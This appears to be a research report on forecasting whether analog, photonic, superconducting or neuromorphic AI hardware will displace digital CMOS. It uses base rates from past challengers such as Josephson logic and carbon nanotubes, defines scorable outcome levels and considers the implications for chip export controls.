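# Forecasting alternative AI hardware from the record of past challengers to digital CMOS

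## Digital CMOS, its challengers and forecasting from base rates

Digital CMOS is the standard way of building logic chips. CMOS stands for complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor, after the paired silicon transistors that do the switching, and "digital" means the chip represents data as zeros and ones. Laptop processors work this way, as do the graphics processing units (GPUs) and other accelerators that train and run AI models. Researchers and companies have proposed alternatives for about sixty years. Here, a *challenger* is a technology that people have seriously proposed and funded to do general or AI computation in place of digital CMOS. In 1997, Fowler's *On Some Modern Uses of the Electron in Logic and Memory* reviewed four decades of challengers. They included logic built from tunnel diodes, magnetic cores, and light sources paired with photoconductors, and none had won more than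 a niche from silicon.

Developers of analog, photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic hardware for AI promise large savings in energy or time over digital CMOS. One way to judge those promises is to study the physics of each device. Another is to start the forecast from how often earlier challengers to CMOS succeeded.

### The CMOS gate and the restored signal

A MOS transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on its control terminal creates or removes a conducting channel in the silicon underneath. An n-channel transistor conducts when that voltage is high, and a p-channel transistor conducts when it is low.

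The simplest logic gate is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. It has a p-channel transistor between the power supply and the output, and an n-channel transistor between the output and ground. A single input wire controls both. When the input is 0, the p-channel transistor conducts and charges the output wire to the supply voltage. When the input is 1, the n-channel transistor conducts and drains the wire to ground. MIT OpenCourseWare's *CMOS Technology* (2017) explains that the current stops once the output has settled, so an idle gate draws almost no power. Larger gates follow the same plan. For example, a gate with two p-channel transistors in parallel between the supply and the output, and two n-channel transistors in series between the output and ground, outputs a 0 only when both inputs are 1. Enough copies of this gate can compute any logical function.

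The great strength of digital circuits is how they handle the small voltage errors that occur in any real circuit. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) first describes an analog system that lacks this strength, in which a picture is encoded as a continuously varying voltage and passed through a chain of blocks that copy or invert it. Each block adds a small error, which later blocks cannot remove because the slightly wrong voltage is also the correct voltage for a slightly different picture. The errors accumulate and blur the picture.

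A digital gate avoids this by holding its outputs to a stricter standard than its inputs. In one of the course's examples, an inverter outputs at most 0.5 volts for a 0 and at least 3.5 volts for a 1, but accepts anything up to 1 volt as a 0 and anything from 3 volts as a 1. The wire between two such gates can therefore pick up half a volt of noise and the second gate will still produce a clean level. This requires amplification, because the output must fall by at least 3 volts while the input rises from 1 volt to 3. Somewhere in that range, a small change in the input must cause a change at least 1.5 times as large in the output, a ratio called gain. Resistors and other linear components cannot supply this gain on their own.

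Because every gate restores the signal it receives from the one before it, designers can chain gates without limit and put billions of them on a chip. Fowler therefore listed gain and an output that resets to a fixed level among the requirements for any good logic device. He warned that small errors in analog logic tend to spread disastrously after many stages.

### Four families of challenger

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying each number in a list by a stored weight and adding up the products. A layer does this once for every output, so a layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs performs *n*² multiplications. Analog and photonic designs use a physical process to do all of these multiplications and additions in a single pass.

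Analog in-memory computing uses the flow of current through a memory array to compute. Each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to a row, the current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, by Ohm's law, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire, by Kirchhoff's law. For example, if two cells in a column have conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, they pass 0.2 and 0.6 microamperes, for a total of 0.8 microamperes. The claimed advantage is that the weights stay in place, whereas a conventional chip uses much of its time and energy moving them between memory and processor. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate, based partly on experiment and partly on simulation, that such arrays could train networks a hundred times faster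 than GPUs, with a hundredth of the energy. However, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) points out that conductances differ from device to device and may drift during use, so an operator cannot simply copy trained weights from one chip to another.

Photonic computing does the multiplication with light, whereas optical interconnect only carries data between chips as light and leaves the computation electronic. The mainstream structure, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), is a mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers. Each one splits a beam, delays one half slightly and recombines the two, and the delay determines how much light leaves by each exit. With light, signal delay grows only in proportion to distance, many wavelengths can share one channel, and energy use is concentrated at the edges of the array.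 The advantage does not come from raw speed, because signals in a silicon waveguide travel at 0.3 to 0.5 times the speed of light in a vacuum, about as fast as on a good electrical line, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). The same review reports that developers have largely turned from general-purpose optical logic, which would need signal restoration between stages, to special-purpose and mostly analog accelerators.

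A resistive memory array and a passive optical mesh are both linear, so neither can restore its own signals. Designers therefore usually convert the results back to digital numbers between layers, with digital-to-analog converters at the array's inputs and analog-to-digital converters at its outputs. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) describes this arrangement for memory arrays. Larger arrays need fewer conversions per multiplication. An 8-by-8 array performs 64 multiplications with 16 conversions, and a 256-by-256 array performs 65,536 with 512. But Markovic and colleagues put the limit for purely resistive arrays at a few hundred cells on a side, because current leaks along unintended paths. Converter power also rises with precision. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, it doubles with every added bit, so going from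 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by sixteen. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", the point at which conversion takes more resources than the analog computation it serves.

Superconducting logic is digital but replaces the transistor with the Josephson junction, a switch made of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them, which works at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. In the most common type of circuit, a voltage pulse represents a 1 and its absence a 0. Mustafa and Köse (2026), in *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics*, describe the pulse as about 1 millivolt high and 2 picoseconds long, with an area of exactly one quantum of magnetic flux. Each switching event uses around 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and circuits can run at tens to hundreds of gigahertz. One 8-bit microprocessor reached 57.2 gigahertz on 11.2 milliwatts. Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues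 at the Belgian research centre imec (2024), in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, claim about twenty times the frequency of CMOS for a hundredth of the on-chip power, excluding the power used for refrigeration. They also projected, from a performance model based on measurements of individual components, that 64 superconducting processors would train large language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Nobody has built the machine. Density is a weak point, since their process fits about 4 million junctions on a square millimetre, while the CMOS they compare it with fits some 170 million transistors. Mustafa and Köse do not expect superconducting electronics to replace CMOS fully and favour hybrids of the two.

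Neuromorphic hardware is modeled on the brain. Circuits that act as neurons add up incoming signals and send a brief spike when their state crosses a threshold. Weighted connections that act as synapses sit next to them and hold the memory. Designers hope to save energy because signals travel short distances and a neuron that does not spike sends nothing. The term describes an architecture, which can be built from analog or digital circuits. The field began in the 1980s with analog transistor circuits (Furber, 2023, *Digital neuromorphic technology*), but digital versions behave more repeatably and can use the most advanced chip processes. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) compares five neuromorphic processors, three of which (Intel's Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and IBM's TrueNorth) are digital. IBM's HERMES, by contrast, multiplies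 inside an analog memory array and could equally be classed as analog in-memory computing. A forecaster has to sort such chips by how they compute, because Loihi 2's success would count in favor of digital CMOS.

In all four families, the most impressive figures describe a device or a computing core, but a buyer needs a whole system. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) compared published machine-learning accelerators and found that those using novel devices broadly performed worse than digital CMOS, with no clear trend of improvement. The clearest evidence came from recognising handwritten digits, a small task by current standards, and the survey is five years old. Still, the novel devices already had attractive physical properties then, and these had not generally made the finished accelerators better than digital CMOS ones.

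### Forecasting from a reference class

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to correct forecasts that rely too heavily on the details of the case at hand. They advised forecasters to choose a set of similar past cases, the *reference class*, and find out how those cases turned out. Forecasters should then make their own estimate for the present case and move it towards the class average. The less accurate such estimates have been in the past, the further they should move it. Suppose novels of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, and the editor's past forecasts correlate with sales at 0.3. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.3 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 6,400 copies.

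Kahneman once belonged to a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish within 18 to 30 months, as he and Dan Lovallo described in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). One member, an expert in the field, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The same expert had just made a forecast in line with everyone else's. The team took eight years to finish.

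Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes its use on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had added about a quarter to their base estimate of £255 million for contingencies, for a total budget of about £320 million. The record of earlier rail projects implied that they needed to add 57%, for a total of about £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget.

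A forecast of a challenger's outcome starts from a *base rate*, the share of cases in the reference class that ended in a given way. The forecaster can then use Bayes' rule to adjust for new evidence, multiplying the starting odds by how many times more common that evidence is among successes than among failures. With a hypothetical base rate of 1 in 20, the starting odds are 1 to 19. If the challenger has a feature that was three times as common among successes as among failures, the odds become 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. Generous funding would not change the forecast if past failures had been just as well funded as past successes.

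The main objection to forecasting from base rates is that any case belongs to many classes. The logician John Venn made this point in the nineteenth century in *The Logic of Chance*, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. A company that makes photonic AI chips is a challenger to digital CMOS, but it can also be classed as a maker of special-purpose accelerators, a supplier of optical parts to data centres or a venture-funded chip start-up. Each class may have a different success rate, so a forecaster can pick the one that supports a preferred conclusion. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That advice is hard to apply here because the narrowest class, photonic AI processors, contains hardly any cases with known outcomes. A more workable defence is to fix the rule for including cases before counting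 the outcomes, then repeat the count with other defensible classes. The more the resulting success rates differ, the wider the range of the forecast has to be.

### Why the answer matters for governance

Advanced AI chips come from very few factories, and governments use this to restrict access to them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is physical, measurable and made by an extremely concentrated supply chain. A few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are *fab-centered controls*, meaning rules that get much of their force from this concentration. A successful challenger might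 not need the same factories. The superconducting process that Kundu and colleagues describe uses an older kind of lithography, suited to chips several generations behind the leading edge. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that hardware progress limits compute governance, and they recommend that regulators periodically review which technologies they control. The urgency of these reviews depends on how widely a challenger is used. A niche product would have little effect on fab-centered controls, but a challenger that did a tenth or more of the world's AI computation, on chips from factories outside the controls' reach, would seriously weaken them.

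## Stating the question so that it can be scored

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true, and the question "Will photonic chips succeed?" is too vague for that. An optimist could answer yes as soon as one laboratory buys a photonic processor, or once optical interconnect, which carries data but does not compute, is common in data centres. A sceptic could still answer no after photonic processors had taken 5% of the market. The question also has no deadline, so the two could disagree indefinitely.

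In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, forecast that Apple's iPhone had no chance of "any significant market share". The iPhone went on to take 42% of the American smartphone market but only 6% of the world market for all mobile phones, according to Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*. Ballmer had named neither a market nor a share, so whether his forecast looks absurd or defensible depends on which figure is used. In a master class that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that well-known pundits make dramatic predictions without conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so their accuracy can't be assessed.

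*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for deciding whether a forecasting question is clear enough to use. The date must be unambiguous and every cutoff explicit, down to whether "50%" means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%". The source that settles the answer must also be clear, and no technicality should produce an answer contrary to the spirit of the question. Overall, ten people who looked at the question and the source should broadly agree on the outcome. To meet this standard, a question about AI hardware needs a rule for what counts as a challenger, a scale of outcomes, a set of deadlines and a source of data.

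### Device, architecture and data representation

People may call a chip "a new kind of computer" for different reasons. *Beyond CMOS* (2023), a chapter of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), separates computing technology into layers. The lowest layer is the physical quantity that holds the information, such as the position of a bead on an abacus or the charge at a point in a CMOS circuit. A *device*, such as a transistor, holds that quantity and changes it. The *data representation* is how devices encode information, usually as binary digits or as a continuous analog signal. The *architecture* is the arrangement of devices into larger units and the way those units compute.

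Hardware counts as a challenger if it replaces the transistors that do the arithmetic, the binary representation of data, or both. A new architecture alone is not enough. Superconducting logic qualifies because it replaces the transistors, though its data is still binary. Analog in-memory computing qualifies even where it keeps the transistors, because it represents data with analog values. Photonic computing usually replaces both.

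Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) replaces neither binary numbers nor CMOS gates. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of units that multiply and add. Each unit passes its results straight to its neighbours, so a number fetched from memory once can be used in many multiplications. Tye and colleagues note that this layout fits a lot of computation into a small area. The TPU also uses bfloat16, a 16-bit binary format that, by an estimate they cite, cuts energy use by a factor of about 1.5 compared with the conventional 16-bit format.

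Counting the TPU as a challenger would badly distort a forecast, because it would add to the record a large success that has no bearing on computing with light, superconductors or analog arrays. *AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 GPUs.

### Five outcome levels

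| Level | Outcome | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abandoned | The challenger never reached level 1, and nobody has funded work towards a computing product for five years |
| 1 | Niche product | At least ten customers independent of the developer buy it for regular use within one year |
| 2 | Component in a CMOS-based system | Manufacturers ship at least 10,000 systems within one year that combine it with digital CMOS processors, and it does part of the arithmetic |
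| 3 | At least 10% of the world's AI computation | It provides at least 10% of the world's installed AI computing capacity |
| 4 | Most of the world's AI computation | It provides more than 50% of that capacity |

The figures for levels 1 and 2 are conventions that exclude demonstrations and pilot projects. Other figures would be defensible if the forecaster picks them before looking at the outcomes. For challengers that predate the market for AI chips, the shares in levels 3 and 4 are shares of general-purpose computing instead.

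A challenger keeps the highest level it has reached, so a machine that sold to a few dozen laboratories and then disappeared is a niche product (level 1), not an abandoned project (level 0). A challenger still under development is a censored case, meaning that its final level is not yet known, but it can have a definite status on a given date. For example, the answer to "Will it reach level 1 by the end of 2030?" is no if it still has no product on that date.

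Levels 3 and 4 refer to installed capacity because companies rarely publish how much computation their chips actually perform. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate that the largest data centres had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, so level 3 would have required about 4.4 million.

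The threshold is rising fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that additions to capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate until mid-2030, it would be 39 times as large, and a 10% share would be about 170 million H100-equivalents. Fast growth also helps newcomers, because recent chips make up most of the total. At 2.5-fold growth, the latest year's sales account for 60% of all capacity ever sold. A challenger that went from nothing to 10% of sales would hold about 6% of capacity after one year and 8.4% after two. To reach 10% of capacity within one year, it would need a sixth of that year's sales.

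The choice of unit can change the answer. In Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold by an index of inference performance, whereas capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, so a challenger with fast arithmetic but slow memory could pass 10% in 8-bit operations and miss it on the index. The 8-bit measure is better for settling the question because it already covers the chips that make up most of the world's supply. However, it reflects nominal specifications, and it needs two additions for analog and photonic hardware.

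First, the rate must cover the whole accelerator, including its converters. Second, low-precision operations must count for less. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes four multiplications of 4-bit numbers, so an array that is accurate only to 4 bits should get credit for at most a quarter of its advertised rate.

### Deadlines, scores and data

The deadlines are the last days of 2030, 2035 and 2040. The 2030 deadline mostly tests hardware that already exists in some form, while 2040 leaves time for a technology still in the laboratory. "Will photonic chips succeed?" becomes a set of questions such as "Will photonic computing provide at least 10% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, by 31 December 2035?" With four thresholds (levels 1 to 4) and three deadlines, each family of challengers has twelve questions. Because a challenger keeps the highest level it has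 reached, the probability of reaching a given level can't be lower for a later deadline.

A common way to score the answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 5% to an event that did not happen scores 0.0025, and one who gave 40% scores 0.16. If the event had happened, their scores would have been 0.9025 and 0.36. One rare event cannot show which forecaster was better calibrated, so it helps to ask about several families and levels, although the answers will be related.

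Levels 3 and 4 can be scored from shipment data. Epoch AI's sales database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, and it may add other manufacturers as they expand production. When a company does not disclose how many chips it sells, Epoch AI often divides its revenue by an estimated price. The same method would work for a challenger. For example, a company with $3 billion in chip revenue and an average price of $20,000 has sold 150,000 chips. If each chip counts as three H100s, that is 450,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of the world total in July 2026.

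These estimates are rough. The model estimated 2.54 million Nvidia Blackwell chips through October 2025, while Nvidia's own figure was 3 million. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, so a challenger with an estimated share of 10% might actually have between 7% and 15%. The question should state in advance that the central estimate decides the outcome, because close cases would otherwise be open to dispute.

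Records of which hardware trained or serves leading models are a weaker source. Epoch AI lists the training hardware for only 1,199 of the 3,731 models in its database. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found no sign of the training chips for more than 40% of them. They describe serving hardware as just as opaque. Such records can still settle the narrower question of whether any developer will disclose that it trained a frontier model on a challenger. The absence of a disclosure would count as a no, and a disclosure would be an early sign of level 3 but not proof of it. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out.

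### Rulings on hard cases

Analog arrays made in an ordinary CMOS factory count as challengers because they represent data in analog form, even if they consist entirely of standard transistors. The factory matters for governance but not for this classification. Some in-memory chips instead place digital adders beside the memory cells and keep every number in binary. These count as digital CMOS with a new architecture, so the label "in-memory" does not determine whether a chip is a challenger.

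Photonic chips with electronic memory and control also count as challengers if light does some of the multiplying. A stricter rule would exclude almost every serious design, since even the optimistic ones rely on electronics for storage. IRDS lists special-purpose cores on a CMOS platform as the nearer-term focus and places a full replacement for digital CMOS further off. Only operations that the challenger itself performs count towards levels 3 and 4, so that the electronics don't inflate the result. If photonic accelerators made up 12% of the world's capacity and light did three quarters of their arithmetic, photonic computing would be credited with 9% and would miss level 3.

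Digital spiking chips such as Intel's Loihi are not challengers, because their spikes are messages made of bits and ordinary logic gates update their neurons. They are excluded even though spike timing carries information, which could be seen as a new data representation. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (Jaeger, 2020) accurately describes large digital neuromorphic chips as emulating neural spiking. A chip whose neurons or synapses are analog circuits counts as a challenger.

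Wafer-scale processors are not challengers either. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras, the best-known company in this field, makes a single processor from a wafer. This shortens the paths between parts of the processor but leaves the transistors and binary arithmetic unchanged. Cerebras has trained a family of language models on its own hardware, so a careless reader of training records could count it as a success for alternative computing.

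New transistor shapes also count as digital CMOS. Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, describes Intel's tri-gate transistor, which cut leakage current about tenfold, and a vertical transistor from IBM and Samsung, which in simulation gave twice the performance of a comparable existing design at equal power. He leaves open whether such advances are evolution or breakthrough, and argues that a new technology needs at least a tenfold gain in performance to replace the dominant one. That threshold may be a sensible way to predict winners, but using it to select the reference class would be a mistake, because it would exclude weak candidates and leave their failures uncounted.

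Materials are harder to classify than shapes. IRDS treats a silicon transistor with a channel of another material as an extension of CMOS, and this report does not count it as a challenger. Logic that uses no silicon transistors, such as gallium arsenide logic, is a challenger even when it is digital, because it replaces the device and much of the manufacturing process.

### The factory question

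The outcome levels don't cover whether manufacturers could make the hardware in volume without a leading-edge fab, but governments that rely on fab-centered controls need to know this. The answer is yes if commercial production lines without extreme ultraviolet lithography can supply every chip in the system, at 1,000 wafers a month or more, and the system still performs as advertised. The volume threshold is again a convention, meant to exclude research lines. The requirement to include every chip matters more, because the part that does the novel arithmetic is often not the hardest to make.

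Suppose that by 2035 a photonic accelerator does 15% of the world's AI computation. An older factory makes its optical circuits, but each unit also contains a digital control chip that only a leading-edge fab can produce. Photonic computing would then have reached level 3, but a government could still restrict the accelerator by restricting the control chip. Conversely, a superconducting processor might need only older lithography but never have more than a dozen customers.

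A forecaster should therefore estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them. In a hypothetical case, if a challenger had a 5% chance of reaching level 3 by 2035, and a 40% chance of not needing a leading-edge fab if it got there, the chance of both would be 2%. The second estimate must be conditional on reaching level 3, because the version that wins a large market may depend on more advanced chips than the prototypes do.

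## Listing the past challengers

A list of past challengers made from memory would favour the famous ones. To be counted here, a candidate has to pass three tests:

- Its backers proposed the technology as a replacement for mainstream digital logic, either in general or for AI.
- More than one laboratory had funding to work on it.
- Somebody built at least one working circuit, in which several of the new devices together performed a logical or arithmetic operation.

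"Mainstream" has to mean mainstream at the time, because CMOS was not always the incumbent. According to Fowler, CMOS took over high-speed logic in about 1990. Until then, the fastest computers used bipolar transistors, an older type that draws far more power, and the early challengers competed with those.

| Challenger | Years | Main backers | Best demonstration | Highest level | Censored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
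| Cryotrons | Late 1950s–1960s | MIT, IBM, General Electric | Small integrated circuits | 0 | No |
| Tunnel-diode logic | Late 1950s–1960s | IBM, RCA, General Electric | Fast gates and small memories | 0 | No |
| Josephson logic | 1967–about 1990 | IBM, US National Security Agency (NSA), Japanese government | 4-bit processors | 0 | No |
| Gallium arsenide logic | 1970s–1990s | US Defense Department, Convex, Cray Computer | Convex supercomputers on sale | 1 | No |
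| Optical logic | 1980s–early 1990s | AT&T Bell Labs, US Defense Department | Small optical processor | 0 | No |
| Analog neural chips | Mid-1980s–1990s | Intel, AT&T Bell Labs, Synaptics | Intel neural chip on sale | 1 | No |
| Single-flux-quantum logic | 1985– | US and Japanese governments, Hypres, imec | 8-bit processor at 57.2 gigahertz | None yet | Yes |
| DNA computing | 1994– | US research agencies | Square roots of 4-bit numbers | None yet | Yes |
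| Molecular electronics | 1990s– | US Defense Department, Hewlett-Packard (HP) | Simple gates, 160-kilobit memory | None yet | Yes |
| Quantum-dot cellular automata | 1993– | University of Notre Dame, US research agencies | Single logic gate | None yet | Yes |
| Spin logic | 1990– | US chip industry consortium, Intel | Adder made of magnetic gates | None yet | Yes |
| Carbon nanotube transistors | 1998– | IBM, Stanford, MIT, US Defense Department | 16-bit processor with 14,000 transistors | None yet | Yes |
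| Graphene transistors | 2004– | IBM, European Union | Rings of inverters | None yet | Yes |
| Tunnel transistors | 2000s– | US and European research programmes, IBM | Inverters | None yet | Yes |
| Memristor-based computing (HP's "The Machine") | 2008–2010s | HP | Prototype with ordinary processors | Excluded | – |

Fourteen of the fifteen candidates pass. No challenger on the list has displaced mainstream logic. Of the six closed cases, four never became products and two (gallium arsenide logic and analog neural chips) reached a niche. The other eight are censored, meaning their final outcomes are not yet known, and none has reached level 1.

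All the closed cases began before 1990, but their age only partly explains why they are closed. Large companies ran many of the early programmes and could end them on a particular day, as IBM did with Josephson logic on 23 September 1983. Mody's *The Diverse Ecology of Electronic Materials* describes how chip companies later cut back their long-range research and relied on universities, consortia and government agencies instead. A field spread over many university groups can shrink for decades without anyone cancelling it. Whether anyone is still working towards a computing product in DNA computing, molecular electronics or quantum-dot cellular automata is a matter of judgement, but research continues in all three, so they count as censored here.

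### The less familiar cases

A *cryotron* is a superconducting wire that becomes resistive when a current in a second wire produces a strong enough magnetic field around it, so one current can switch another. It competed with the transistor in the late 1950s and early 1960s and was then forgotten. Mody cites an argument that the first integrated circuit was a cryotron circuit made by Dudley Buck and Ken Shoulders, not a semiconductor circuit.

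In a *tunnel diode*, electrons tunnel through a thin barrier, and over part of the operating range the current falls as the voltage rises. This allows amplification and very fast switching. But the device has only two terminals, so its input and output share a wire, and a logic gate built from it can disturb the gate that drives it.

*Single-flux-quantum logic*, the usual form of superconducting logic, represents bits by pulses. IBM's older programme used the same Josephson junctions but represented bits by steady voltages. Fowler objected to the older circuits partly because they needed resetting in every cycle, which single-flux-quantum circuits avoid.

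*DNA computing* began in 1994, when Leonard Adleman solved a seven-city route-finding problem by mixing strands of DNA. Researchers later built logic gates from reacting strands, though a calculation could take hours. DNA computing barely passes the first test, because much of the early interest was in a few hard search problems. However, *Computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf and Leland, 2015) includes biological and chemical computing in its table of options for extending digital electronics, with a long timescale and high risk.

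*Molecular electronics* would use single molecules, or small clusters of them, as switches. According to the industry's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the predecessor of the IRDS, the attraction is that all molecules of one type are identical and can assemble themselves into dense circuits. But ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2009) warned that some apparent switching came from metal filaments growing between the electrodes rather than from the molecules. The 160-kilobit memory would not satisfy the third test on its own, but the simple AND and OR gates that researchers at HP and the University of California, Los Angeles, made in 1999 satisfy it.

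In *quantum-dot cellular automata*, each cell holds electrons in one of two arrangements and pushes its neighbour into a matching one, so a signal can travel without a current flowing from cell to cell. In 1997, Fowler called this an unrealised proposal and saw no clear gain in density or speed. A group at Notre Dame built a working gate in 1999, but it operated only at a small fraction of a degree above absolute zero.

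*Spin logic* stores and processes bits as directions of magnetisation. It passes the third test because researchers have built gates from small magnets and magnetic wires. Its best-known device, the spin transistor, would fail on its own, since IRDS reported in 2023 that nobody had yet verified its full operation in an experiment.

*Carbon nanotube transistors* conduct through rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre across. Delft University of Technology and IBM separately demonstrated the first ones in 1998, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing After Carbon Nanotube FETs*, and IBM built the first nanotube circuit in 2006. When flat silicon transistors reached their limits, manufacturers moved to finFETs, which are silicon transistors with a raised channel, rather than to nanotubes. According to Etiemble, a nanotube computer built in 2013 had 178 transistors and ran at 1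 kilohertz, and a 2019 nanotube processor had about half as many transistors as Intel's 8086 of 1978. According to IRDS, the purity target is 99.9999%, or at most one metallic tube in a million, and much work remains.

*Graphene transistors* use a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Electrons move through it very easily, but it has no band gap, the range of energies electrons cannot have, which lets a transistor shut off its current. In several of the devices that ITRS reviewed in 2009, the "on" current was only 2.5 to 7 times the "off" current. A transistor made from another atomically thin material, molybdenum disulphide, later reached a ratio of about 100 million.

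*Tunnel transistors* are designed to save energy by switching at a lower voltage. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, the gate voltage must rise by at least 60 millivolts to increase a small current tenfold. A tunnel transistor can need less because its gate controls tunnelling through a barrier. The lowest figure in the IRDS review was about 20 millivolts, but at a current of 0.1 picoamperes per micrometre of width. Even low-power chips need at least 1 microampere per micrometre, ten million times as much. A more promising device stayed below 60 millivolts at currents up to about 0.3 microamperes per micrometre.

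HP's computer, The Machine, fails the first test because its logic would have remained digital CMOS. Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* describes the plan to replace main memory and storage with memristors and connect them by light to conventional processors. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store data without power. The large prototype that the company showed in 2017 used ordinary memory chips instead of memristors. Memristor arrays that perform multiplication belong to analog in-memory computing.

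### How the choice of cases changes the count

Someone else could apply a similar rule and end up with a different list.

| Change to the list | Cases | Closed | Censored | Displacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Count DNA, molecular and quantum-dot computing as abandoned | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Add five forgotten projects | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Merge the superconducting cases, and merge the carbon cases | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
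| Split tunnel transistors and spin logic by device | 23 | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Count five Josephson programmes separately | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Drop nanotube, graphene and tunnel transistors | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Add three memory technologies | 17 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Add quantum computing | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Add CMOS as a challenger to bipolar logic | 15 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The five forgotten projects come from a 1993 article by the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, which Mody quotes. Landauer listed logic proposals that became major efforts before their backers abandoned them. Besides tunnel diodes and Josephson junctions, he named Gunn-effect logic (based on a microwave semiconductor device), ferrite-core logic, circuits of light emitters and photoconductors, fluid logic and parametric microwave logic. A careful forecaster would check each one against the rule, because some may have done better than their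 obscurity suggests. For example, Japanese companies sold computers built from parametrons, a related kind of parametric device, in the late 1950s. There are surely other omissions. Landauer and Fowler both worked at IBM, so their lists probably overrepresent what IBM tried or considered.

Landauer also complained that a technology's advocates publicise its advantages, while doubters have little reason to speak up until very late. This affects the "best demonstration" column because it mostly lists results that advocates chose to publish.

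The count of failures depends most on how broadly a forecaster defines a technology. Cryotrons, Josephson logic and single-flux-quantum logic are all superconducting, so a forecaster could treat them as one technology with a seventy-year history. That technology would be a censored case, its outcome still unknown, and two clear failures would drop out of the record. If the forecaster also merged 1980s optical logic with today's photonic computing, and the old analog neural chips with today's analog in-memory computing, only tunnel diodes and gallium arsenide would still count as failures.

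Narrow categories, by contrast, lengthen the list. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (Nikonov and Young, 2013) compares thirteen devices, including three tunnel transistors and eight devices that use spin. Listing these eleven separately would raise the total to 23, although some were still only concepts and would fail the working-circuit test. The rows can also overlap. A magnetic gate that the Notre Dame researchers reported in 2006 could count as spin logic or as a magnetic version of quantum-dot cellular automata.

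Counting programmes can make related failures look independent. IBM, AT&T, Sperry, the NSA and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry all pursued Josephson computing, but the smaller American groups were following IBM, and all five faced the same physics. Counting companies is worse, because a company can outlive its technology. Synaptics started with analog neural chips and prospered by making touchpads for laptops. Technologies are the best unit for a forecast about technologies, provided the forecaster remembers that related ones tend to fail for related reasons.

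Nanotube, graphene and tunnel transistors are also borderline, because ITRS and IRDS have treated them mainly as ways to extend CMOS. They stay on the list because circuits built entirely from them would use no conventional silicon transistors.

Memory technologies are a poor guide to logic, because a memory cell needs no gain and only has to hold a state that other circuits can write and read. The three in the table are magnetic memory, resistive memory and 3D XPoint, which Intel and Micron announced in 2015. None of them does arithmetic, but all three reached the market, so including them would make new hardware look much more likely to find a use.

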